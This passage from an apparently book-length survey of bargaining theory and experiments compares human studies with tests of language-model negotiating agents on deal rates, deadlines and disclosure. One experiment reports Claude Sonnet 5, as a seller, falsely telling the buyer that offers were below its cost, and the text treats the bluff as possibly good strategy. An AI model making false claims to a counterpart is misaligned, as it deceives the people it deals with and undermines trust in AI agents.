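A simplified version shows when such a union should risk a strike. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be 2 or 6 dollars, and the uninformed player can make one final demand. Demanding just under 2 is safe. Demanding just under 6 is better because it succeeds half the time and earns about 3 on average, but the talks then fail whenever the pie is small. If the pie is instead equally likely to be 4 or 6, the safe demand earns about 4, so there is no reason to risk failure. In general, failures make sense when the small pie, as a fraction of the large one, is less than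 the probability that the pie is large. Forsythe and colleagues derived this condition for any bargaining procedure, and Camerer and colleagues report that the results of Forsythe's group went in the direction it predicts.

Camerer and colleagues extended the design to six equally likely pie sizes, from $1 to $6, with a deal feasible at every size. They ran 120 rounds with 110 participants at Caltech and UCLA, who met a new random partner each round. The two players had ten seconds to move markers along a scale to show how much the uninformed player should get, and they had a deal if the markers stayed together for 1.5 seconds.

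In theory, players should reach more deals when the pie is larger. An informed player who says the pie is small has to risk losing the deal to be believed, and has more to lose when the pie is large. To get exact predictions, Camerer and colleagues worked out two equilibria. In one, the players always split the pie equally. In the other, they split pies of up to 4 dollars equally, and the uninformed player gets 2 dollars from any larger pie. Fewer deals fail in the second equilibrium.

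| Pie | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deal rate | 42% | 48% | 54% | 69% | 73% | 81% |
| Predicted, equal splits | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Predicted, fewest failures | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People reached deals more often when the pie was larger, as predicted, but they failed to agree more often than in either equilibrium. These failures cost them 32% of the money available, compared with 24% in the equal-split equilibrium and 10% in the equilibrium with the fewest failures. Private information can account for some of the loss, but neither equilibrium explains why 19% of the six-dollar cases failed. The ten-second limit may be one cause, since more than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. People also disagree in 10% to 20% of cases in some experiments where theory predicts no disagreement.

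For a pie of a given size, each extra dollar in the uninformed player's first demand was also associated with a deal rate about five percentage points lower. This is what we would expect if shading loses deals, but the players who opened high may also have been the stubborn ones.

Field data can show how people shade their offers, but seldom how much they lose by doing so, because their true limits are unknown. The 25 million eBay negotiations mentioned earlier come from a 2020 study of the site's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers and sellers exchange offers, by Matthew Backus and colleagues. Sellers lowered their prices and buyers raised their offers over successive rounds, patient buyers paid less, and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. These patterns fit a market where people hide their limits and reveal them slowly.

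### An early test with Gemini

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate a price. They gave each side one of ten limits, from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran each of the 100 combinations ten times. Neither agent knew anything about the other's limit.

The agents made deals in 91.8% of the cases where the buyer's limit was higher than the seller's, and realised 92.7% of the available gains. They also made deals in about 5% of the cases where it was lower. Deng and colleagues had repeated in the prompt that the limits were absolute, because in earlier trials the agents had sometimes treated them as targets.

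Deng and colleagues compare their result with a theoretical ceiling of about 74%, but warn that the settings differ. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 74% figure applies to the least favourable distribution of limits. Rational traders can reach 84% when the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gemini's agents also had no probabilities for the limits, so there is no equilibrium to compare them with.

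In one conversation, the seller's limit was 1,000 and the buyer's was 1,100. The buyer offered 1,050, which would have given the seller a profit of 50, but the seller asked for 1,200 and the buyer ended the conversation. Rejecting 1,050 was a reasonable gamble for a seller who could not see the buyer's limit, though it lost the sale. However, Deng and colleagues found that deal rates were fairly stable across the combinations of limits that allowed a deal. In the sealed-bid equilibrium, failures occur only when there is little to gain. Gemini's agents sometimes failed when there was a lot to gain, so hidden limits and rational shading are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

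### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (April 2026) ran a larger test in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models from 2025 bargained over second-hand goods and Amazon products. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and all 25 pairings negotiated the same 400 feasible and 200 infeasible cases.

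The agents bargained through tool calls, which are structured commands that software carries out, and this avoids the misread transcripts described earlier. The commands let them make an offer, accept or reject the standing offer, send a message, look up past prices or quit. The seller posted a price first, and the talks could last up to ten rounds. The prompt included a rule never to accept a loss and bargaining advice, such as to open aggressively and concede in shrinking steps.

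| Model | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 94.4% | 92.1% | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% |

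The deal rates are for feasible cases, and the surplus shares are averages over completed deals. About 6% of feasible cases broke down. The breakdown rate ranged from 0.7% when o3 bargained with itself to 17% when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether 6% is good depends on how hard the cases were, and many were easy. For a second-hand item listed at 100 dollars, Bergemann and colleagues drew the seller's limit from between 30 and 45 and the buyer's from between 20 and 105. A fixed price of 45 would suit every seller, close eight out of nine feasible cases without bargaining, and realise about 98% of the surplus. Amazon products, which made up 40% of the catalogue, often have a narrower range of past prices, which leaves less room for this shortcut. Still, a deal rate above 90% is weaker evidence of skill here than it would be in the sealed-bid game with limits spread evenly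 from 0 to 1.

Bergemann and colleagues emphasise that o3 had the highest deal rate and surplus share in both roles, although a tough bargainer might be expected to lose more deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any of them. In a sealed-bid game, an ask that high would lose nearly every sale. Over ten rounds, a seller can start high and still make the sale if it lowers its price before the buyer leaves.

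A trade-off between share of the surplus and deal rate remains. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the slowest and won a large share of the surplus, but it had the lowest deal rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results as a buyer are harder to explain, because it conceded the fastest and still closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to its accommodating style, but its negotiations were also the shortest, so it may have lost deals by leaving too early. A comparison of only five models cannot separate these explanations.

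The agents seldom signed loss-making deals. In feasible cases, each model did so less than 1% of the time. In infeasible cases, buyers lost money in at most 0.4% of negotiations, but GPT-4.1 did so as a seller in 2.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9%. When o3 was the buyer, these rates rose to 11.5% for GPT-4.1 and 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the losses that these two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro made as sellers in infeasible cases were in negotiations with o3. An agent's record of respecting its limit against mild opponents may therefore be weak evidence of how it would cope with a persistent one.

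### Training a model to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. Then they had the models bargain against GPT-4.1 and trained them with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely.

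The table below shows results against GPT-4.1 in 400 feasible cases. The values in the last three columns are the deal rate multiplied by the average surplus share in closed deals, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model and role | Deal rate before training | After imitation | After reinforcement | Share of all surplus before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
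| 14B seller | 97% | 49% | 99% | 38% | 29% | 40% |
| 14B buyer | 97% | 72% | 96% | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| 8B seller | 80% | 70% | 78% | 26% | 43% | 25% |
| 8B buyer | 70% | 86% | 70% | 16% | 35% | 14% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and in most roles they lost deals as a result. Private and joint interests conflicted when the larger model was the buyer. Imitation raised its share of the surplus by about 9 percentage points but lowered GPT-4.1's by 35. A company that owned the buyer would welcome this training even though it eliminated about a quarter of the deals. As a seller, the same model held out too long and hurt itself as well.

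The 8B buyer was the exception, since imitation raised both its deal rate and its share. It was probably so weak at first that the transcripts taught it basic competence. (The text of the study gives it a starting deal rate of 53.5%, but the 16-point rise reported there matches the 70% in the full results.)

Reinforcement learning brought deal rates and surplus shares back to roughly their starting levels. The same happened against o3-mini, an OpenAI model that the Qwen models had not been trained against. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. In each negotiation, a model could score up to one point for its share of the surplus and up to 1.5 points for well-formed commands and consistent offers. Walking away and making a loss-making deal both scored zero for surplus, so the scoring did not favor a sensible exit over a bad agreement.

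The results in the infeasible cases fit this. The 8B seller agreed to loss-making deals in 4% of these cases before training and in 0.5% or less after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

The scoring is a less convincing explanation for the fall in surplus shares. The last three columns of the table measure the surplus part of the score in feasible cases, and for the 8B model this fell by almost half when it was the seller and by more than half when it was the buyer. Training that worked as intended should not have made the model worse on its own score. Perhaps the points for correct commands outweighed the points for surplus, or the training was unstable. The experiment still shows that training can change a model's breakdown rate from 1% to 51% in the same cases against the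 same opponent.

### Telling both sides the truth

If hidden limits cause breakdowns, revealing them should produce more deals. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this in November 2026 with ten recent models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. They used 15 pairs of limits, all of which left room for a deal. The buyer opened half of the negotiations and the seller opened the rest. Each negotiation lasted two, four or six messages, the last of which could only be an acceptance or a rejection.

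All agents were told their own limit and that both limits came from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100. In the partial condition, they were also told that some price would suit both sides. In the full condition, they were told both exact limits.

Models reached agreement more often under full information in the two cases that Erdogan and colleagues single out. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70% of negotiations under partial information and 93% under full information. With six messages, the rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 rose from 80% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 30 negotiations, and these are the clearest examples from many combinations of model and message limit. They are still good evidence that hidden limits can cause breakdowns between models, because the conditions differed only in whether those limits were disclosed.

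The extra deals were often lopsided. With two messages, the opening agent makes a single offer that the other must accept or reject. When GPT-5.1 opened as the seller, it captured 69% of the surplus under partial information and 97% under full information. An agent that knows the other's exact limit can demand nearly everything with little risk, instead of leaving a margin for error. Longer talks reduced the opener's advantage for most of the models, but Grok 4.7 still took 99% as an opening seller with six messages.

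Erdogan and colleagues combine agreement and balance in one score, which is 1 for an equal split, close to 0 for a very unequal one and 0 for no deal. With six messages, full disclosure raised the average score for seven of the ten models. Efficiency does not depend on how the parties divide the surplus, so the score does not measure it. Grok 4.7 bargained more efficiently with full information, although its score fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

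In bargaining between different models, disclosure helped most when the gap between the limits was small. Across six pairings, it raised the score by 8 to 78 points out of 100 when the gap was 15 or less. When the gap was above 35, its effect ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 9. This matches the sealed-bid theory, under which agents who know only the 20-to-100 range need a gap of at least 20 to trade.

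In one of these conversations, a deal failed after the seller made false claims about its cost. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling with a limit of 22.40, and GPT-5.1 was buying with a limit of 26.60. GPT-5.1 offered 25. In its private reasoning, Claude worked out that this would earn it 2.60 and decided to push for more, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 concluded that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a last offer of 26. Claude rejected that too, again saying that it was below cost. Claude could bluff because its limit was private, and doing so at 25 may have been good strategy. But rejecting 26 was a mistake, because no messages were left and Claude would earn nothing without a deal.

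Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to accept a loss in 8 of its 90 negotiations with a copy of itself when the agents knew only their own limits and the range, in 5 of 90 under partial information, and in none under full information. In 11 of these 13 cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The software blocked the deals and recorded no agreement, so some of the recorded breakdowns were attempts to pay too much or sell for too little. All the models ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have prevented some of these errors.

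When two agents exchanged quantities of two goods, full disclosure lowered the gains realised by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 98% to 91% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. Agents with exact information could find better exchanges, but some used it to demand exchanges that gave them more but reduced the total gains.

### Double auctions

Erdogan and colleagues' most striking result comes from a double auction without negotiation. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, with no messages or second offers. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

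Full disclosure lowered the realised gains for nine of the ten models in this market. The agents in the comparison condition already knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, so full disclosure added only the exact figures. Gains fell from 95% of the maximum to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7, but only from 99% to 91% for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the one model whose gains did not fall.

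The matching caused almost none of the loss, since the market would have realised over 99% of the gains if every worthwhile pair that the software formed had traded. Pairs failed to trade because their prices didn't meet. If the desk's buyer and seller knew each other's limits, the seller might ask for 95 and the buyer might bid 65, each hoping to take most of the surplus. In alternating offers, one of them could still accept the other's price, but with simultaneous sealed prices they don't trade and neither gains anything.

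So the auctions don't show that secrecy helps two parties reach a deal when they can answer each other's offers. The auctions also failed in a different pattern from the one hidden limits produce. In the sealed-bid equilibrium, sales with little to gain fail, whereas full disclosure in the auctions did the most damage in markets where every worthwhile trade had a surplus of at least 35.

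## Costly delay and deadlines

Two parties who know each other's limits can still disagree about the price, and each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. How long it makes sense to hold out depends on what they lose by waiting. If the surplus shrinks every round, each rejection leaves less to divide. If there is only a deadline, the surplus stays the same until time runs out, and then the parties lose all of it.

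### Rubinstein's alternating-offers game

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns making offers to divide a surplus. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the surplus shrinks and the person who rejected makes the next offer. There is no last round, and both people know each other's discount factors.

Suppose the desk's seller and buyer are dividing their 40 dollars, and the seller opens. She has to offer the buyer as much as he could get by rejecting and making his own offer a round later, but she has no reason to offer more. He would face the same problem on his turn. Let x1 be the share that the seller keeps when she proposes, x2 the share that the buyer keeps when he proposes, and δ1 and δ2 their discount factors. Each proposer leaves the other exactly the value of waiting:

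1 − x1 = δ2 × x2

1 − x2 = δ1 × x1

Solving for the opening proposer's share gives:

x1 = (1 − δ2) ÷ (1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the seller's share is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%. The seller keeps 21.05 dollars and offers the buyer 18.95 by setting a price of 81.05. If the buyer rejected the offer, he could keep 53% of the remaining 36 dollars, which is also 18.95. He gains nothing by waiting, so he accepts at once.

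Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if neither side believes threats that the other would not carry out. Let m be the smallest share that the seller could get as proposer in any such equilibrium. The buyer can then get at most 1 − δ1m as proposer, because he must leave her at least the value of waiting. She therefore never has to offer him more than δ2(1 − δ1m), so m is at least 1 − δ2(1 − δ1m). Solving for m shows that it is at least as large as the formula. The same argument with best and worst results exchanged shows that her largest possible share is no larger than the formula, so her share must equal it.

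Patience greatly increases a player's share in this game. An opening proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps 94% against an opponent with a factor of 0.4, but only 16% if the factors are reversed.

Whether parties agree immediately depends on what happens while they disagree. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), a second game determines what the players earn during each round of disagreement, and sufficiently patient players may delay agreement, as in Fernandez and Glazer's model of strikes.

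A known last round also changes the predicted split. If there is only one round, the proposer can demand everything. With two rounds and discount factors of 0.9, the opening proposer keeps only 10%, because the other player makes the last offer. With three rounds, the opening proposer keeps 91%. The swings get smaller as the limit gets longer, but with ten rounds the opening proposer should still keep 34%, compared with 53% under Rubinstein's formula, which assumes no deadline. Agreement is still immediate. Since experimenters nearly always give language models a turn limit, Rubinstein's formula is a better guide to when models should agree than to how they should divide the surplus.

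### Does patience matter to people?

Most experimenters have simulated impatience by shrinking the sum being divided after every rejection, or by ending the game at random. Participants tend to stay closer to an equal split than the theory predicts, and some reject an offer and then propose a division that gives them less. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports a version with unequal discount factors, in which learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model of short-sighted learning predicted whether opening proposals would be above or below the previous agreement. The researchers could predict the size of the difference only after adding to the model a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

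Players in such a game don't wait for their money. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, found only one earlier experiment with real delays, published by Paola Manzini in 2001. In her experiment, an immediate agreement paid out the next day and a later one after a month. Manzini measured people's discount factors and told each proposer the opponent's, but the opening offers were essentially unrelated to these discount factors.

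Kim and colleagues varied the payment delay instead of trying to measure patience. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, each play ten games of dividing $50, and paid them for one game chosen at random. The bargaining took place in a single session, but in the main treatment every rejection delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. Each rejection also carried a 25% chance that the game would end with nothing for either player.

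The students with the shorter delay had less to lose by waiting. When they made the opening proposal, they asked for 54.1% on average, compared with 52.1% for students with the longer delay. The difference was statistically significant but small, and about half of all opening proposals were equal splits.

The design partly explains the small difference. If people value money 1% less for each week they wait, Rubinstein's formula predicts shares of about 60% and 55% for the two kinds of proposer, after accounting for the risk that the game ends. The observed difference was less than half the predicted one.

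The advantage disappeared from average demands when Kim and colleagues postponed all payments by an extra week, so that nobody could be paid that day. In another treatment, each rejection delayed both players' payments by a week, but only one player had the extra week's wait. That player asked for more (53.3% against 51.9%), as if both players expected someone who could be paid that day to settle for less.

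Players rejected about a quarter of opening offers, although theory predicts no rejections. Between 8% and 11% of games ended at random before the players agreed, and those pairs lost the whole $50. Kim and colleagues take the rejections as evidence that the players were unsure about each other's preferences, even though they knew the payment schedules.

This design has no direct equivalent for language models because they don't wait for money. An experimenter can instead state a discount factor in the prompt, as in the older human experiments, or run the bargaining on a real clock.

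### Nine models and an equilibrium benchmark

Liang and Xu told each agent both sides' discount factors in the prompt. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment, taking turns to make offers for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40.

The benchmark is an equilibrium based on 2015 work by Feng and colleagues. If the buyer opens, the two agree at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, but a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. This short delay is useful because it lets the low-demand buyer show that demand is low. The benchmark averages 1.25 rounds.

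Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. Their headline averages come from the 2,160 in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. They classified each company's models as flagship, mid-tier or older baseline.

| | Deal rate | Rounds | Efficiency ignoring delay | Efficiency after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
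| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

Delay accounts for 29.2 of the 33.8 points lost. The agents lost the other 4.6 points before any discounting for delay: 2.9 from poor terms, 1.1 from failed deals and 0.6 from loss-making deals. Liang and Xu emphasise a range of 21% to 34%, which is the loss from delay alone under four combinations of discount factors. The total loss ranged from 25% to 39%. The benchmark also loses 3.6 points to delay, so perfect bargaining would not have recovered the whole loss.

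Breakdowns were rare, and all 24 occurred because the agents reached the ten-round limit. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and let agents exchange only numbers, the breakdown rate rose from 1.1% to 3.6% and the talks took slightly longer.

The agents reacted only slightly to the cost of delay. They took 3.39 rounds on average when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 keeps only 16% of its profit if it settles in round 3, so it had a strong incentive to settle in round 1.

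It seems likely that the agents spent most of the extra rounds haggling over the payment. Liang and Xu trace the extra rounds partly to the sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units. That is about halfway between the right quantities for high and low demand, so it suited neither kind of buyer. But these offers can't be the main cause, because negotiations took almost as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds, against 2.99 when the seller did), even though buyers proposed nearly the right quantities (77.8 units with high demand and 41.6 with low).

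The flagship models took the longest and found the best terms, so the ranking depends heavily on how steeply delay is discounted. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds, and discounting cut its efficiency from 98.7% to 50.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had almost the same efficiency before discounting but averaged 2.68 rounds, so its efficiency fell less, to 76.9%.

Holding out can also increase a seller's profit. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the roles were reversed, and the seller's profit was $931 rather than $680.

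As with people, patience moved the division of the surplus in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. Impatient buyers received 40% of the surplus, compared with 13% in the benchmark, and patient buyers received 71%, compared with 91%.

### Discounting when a round takes seconds

The efficiency of 66.2% reflects discount factors set in the prompt, not money lost through actual delay. A round between language models takes seconds. A company that borrows at 10% a year would lose less than a millionth of a deal's value over three rounds of ten seconds each.

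Liang and Xu therefore call the discounted figure a stress test. It measures how much worse results would be if delay were expensive, not what delay costs a real company. That cost depends on things outside the game, such as how long a manager takes to approve each offer. A factor of 0.9 per round would be realistic if, for example, each extra round carried a 10% risk of losing the opportunity.

Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations without any discounting in the prompt or the scoring. The average length rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and undiscounted efficiency did not change significantly. Telling the agents that each round would cost them a tenth of their profit shortened the negotiations by only about 0.6 rounds.

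A company can also give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. Liang and Xu calculated what sellers with a true factor of 0.7 would have earned under different prompts. For seven of the nine models, sellers earned the most when the prompt set the factor at 0.9. The opponent also saw this number, which made the seller look more patient. If both companies exaggerated their patience, their agents would probably take longer to agree, since negotiations in the main experiment were slowest when both sides had a factor of 0.9. Liang and Xu did not test this, because they varied only one side's prompt at a time.

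### Waiting for the last moment

Lawyers often settle just before a trial. In a sample of civil cases cited in *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003), 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial date and 13% on the day itself. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied this deadline effect in the laboratory in 1988. According to Gneezy and colleagues, the details of an experiment affect the clustering of deals near the deadline much less than they affect other bargaining results.

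In 1993, Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove offered a strategic explanation for why bargainers wait until the deadline. The other side must accept an offer made at the last possible moment or get nothing, so a bargainer who loses nothing by waiting should hold back until then.

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test this. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, and after each rejection must either raise the offer or end the game, leaving both with nothing. Without a deadline, a purely selfish responder should keep rejecting until the offer leaves the proposer only one token. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer one token. The researchers ran the game with no deadline, with a three-minute deadline and with a one-minute deadline. Earnings in the last two rows of the table count failed games as zero.

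| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 300 | 450 | 450 |
| Breakdown rate | 12.7% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Responder's tokens in completed deals | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Proposer's tokens per game | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's tokens per game | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Fairness kept the divisions far from the predicted extremes, but the proposers did wait. With a one-minute limit, 87.5% of deals came in the last ten seconds. Players with three minutes made their final offers about a minute later than players with no deadline, so lack of time was not the reason for the delay.

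Proposers gained from waiting, even after counting the deals lost because of it. With a one-minute limit, they earned about one token more per game than with no deadline, while responders earned over three tokens less. Each person played 25 games, so the differences in breakdown rates are less certain than they would be if the 1,200 games were independent.

### Why time pressure helps some negotiations and harms others

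A tighter deadline can cause many more bargaining failures. In 2014 and 2015, 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey bargained in pairs over a salary budget after taking a general knowledge quiz. The instructions said that the better performer had previously received two-thirds of the budget. Better performers tended to open by asking for about two-thirds, while their partners asked for half.

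Pairs with ten minutes failed to agree in 4 of 89 cases, or 4.5%. Pairs with 90 seconds failed in 22 of 70, or 31.4%, and a further group with 45 seconds failed in 38.1%. The students with 90 seconds still had time for five proposals per pair on average. Their opening demands were no further apart than those of the ten-minute pairs, and those who reached a deal had conceded about as much. But the 90-second pairs evidently did not concede fast enough to make up for the shorter time. Half of their deals came in the last five seconds, compared with 31% in the ten-minute group.

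Older research suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of many experiments and found that high time pressure made people concede more and reach agreement more often. The effect on their strategies was stronger in simple negotiations and weaker when the opponent was tough and inflexible.

These findings are compatible because time pressure makes stubbornness riskier, which encourages concessions, but also leaves less time to make them. If the parties start close together and either is willing to move, the extra concessions will usually be enough for a deal. At Bilkent, each student had a reasonable argument for a different division, and each could hope that the other would give way first. The deadline seemed to do more damage in pairs whose opening demands were far apart, although the statistical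 evidence was not conclusive.

The kind of time pressure also matters, and Stuhlmacher and colleagues pooled several kinds. A charge for every minute gives both sides a reason to settle now, whereas a fixed deadline lets them wait without losing money until the end, which the proposers in Gneezy's study exploited. Some of the earlier studies also offered little or no money for a good result, which makes conceding easier. Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure had less effect on cooperation when people had an incentive to perform well.

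### A clock the agents cannot see

A language model can't tell how much time has passed unless its input provides that information. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models can bargain against a real deadline without such information.

Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary and starting date, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the software also deducted the time each message would take to say at 150 words a minute, and the prompt explained this. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start, while in the other they also saw the seconds left at every turn.

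The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they saw the time limit once and in 97 of 300 when they saw the remaining time. Nearly all the failures were wasteful. Each side had an outside offer worth 4,500 points, or 9,000 in total, while the last proposal was worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides together.

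The updates made agents more willing to accept offers. After adjusting for the time limit and the value of the offer, Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the updates. The updates did not make the offers more generous or the conversations longer.

When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of between five and nine messages, the same model closed 98% to 100% of deals. In each of the five failures, one agent chose its outside offer. The agents had exchanged 6.7 messages on average under the invisible clock, so they had enough turns to reach a deal. The comparison is imperfect because a turn limit also removes the need to keep messages short.

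Other models varied widely. The table covers eight of the ten configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tested. The message counts are from the condition without updates.

| Model | Messages per negotiation | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, time updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
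| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 6.7 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 1.9 | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten improvements were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Many configurations ran out of turns. Six of the ten averaged fewer than 3.5 messages per negotiation, and without updates none of these closed more than 1% of deals. GPT-5 used its time on long private reasoning, while the standard GPT-5.1 wrote messages of more than 200 words.

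Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude's low rates may reflect weak bargaining. But Claude also wrote long messages and sent only about three per negotiation. Their turn-limit results are for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so those results cannot show whether Claude bargained poorly or had too few turns.

The size of the effect also depends on how much time the agents have. Without the charge for speech, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed every deal in both conditions when it had two minutes or more. With 30 seconds, the updates raised its deal rate from 1% to 84%. Agents that exchange text at full speed may therefore never run into an ordinary business deadline, but agents that negotiate by telephone or in the last seconds of an auction could lose many deals. In a harder negotiation over eight issues, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without updates and at most 5% with them.

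### Rival explanations and changing baselines

The agents may have lost track of time, forgotten about the deadline, or known it was close without changing their strategy. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a reminder at each turn that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act with urgency. The agents reached more deals with this message than with the countdown, even though it didn't include the time left. An agent can therefore close a deal without knowing how much time is left if something prompts it to stop holding out.

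In May 2026, the researchers ran two further tests on three of the models. In one, agents saw a reminder of the original time limit at every turn. In the other, the prompt told them to estimate, before each move, how much time had passed and how much was left. Each row below covers 300 negotiations per condition, and each test had its own comparison runs.

| Model and test | Limit stated once | Reminder or own estimate | Remaining time shown |
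|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reminder | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, reminder | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, reminder | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Forgetting the deadline explains little, since the reminders helped two models slightly and the third not at all. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to estimate the time worked better than giving it a countdown, so that model could track time well enough when prompted. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the charge for speech, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of deals without the instruction and only 21% to 60% with it. The extra reasoning may have used up the time the model was trying to measure, but the experiment does not establish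 this.

The baselines also changed between batches. When the remaining time was displayed, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 32.3% of deals in the original runs and 23.0% in the first of the new batches. With 300 negotiations in each, chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. The name "chat-latest" does not refer to a fixed version, so OpenAI may have changed the model. Sehgal and colleagues therefore compare conditions only within a batch. They also had to abandon the new tests for Qwen3-8B, because its host no longer offered that version and a replacement did not reproduce the original results. Anyone who measures breakdown rates through a commercial service has the same problem, and could mistake a change in the service for an effect of the experiment when comparing new results with older published figures.

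Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would do better with seven issues, four minutes and no clock. The Bilkent students also failed to speed up their concessions enough, but they knew time was short and could gamble on the other side giving way. GPT-5.1-chat-latest let good offers expire under a time limit, then accepted similar ones when a line of text told it to hurry. This looks less like a gamble than a failure to act on the deadline.

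## Rejecting unequal offers

People who run out of time usually wanted a deal, but people also turn down profitable offers on purpose because they think the other side is keeping too much. They do this even when they know that no better offer will follow. Experimenters study this with the ultimatum game, which reduces bargaining to a single offer.

### One offer and one answer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing. Both players know the sum, and there is no second round.

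If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive offer, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who foresees this should offer the smallest amount allowed, perhaps a cent out of ten dollars, and every game should end in a deal. Hidden reservation prices and costly delay can't explain a rejection, because the game has neither.
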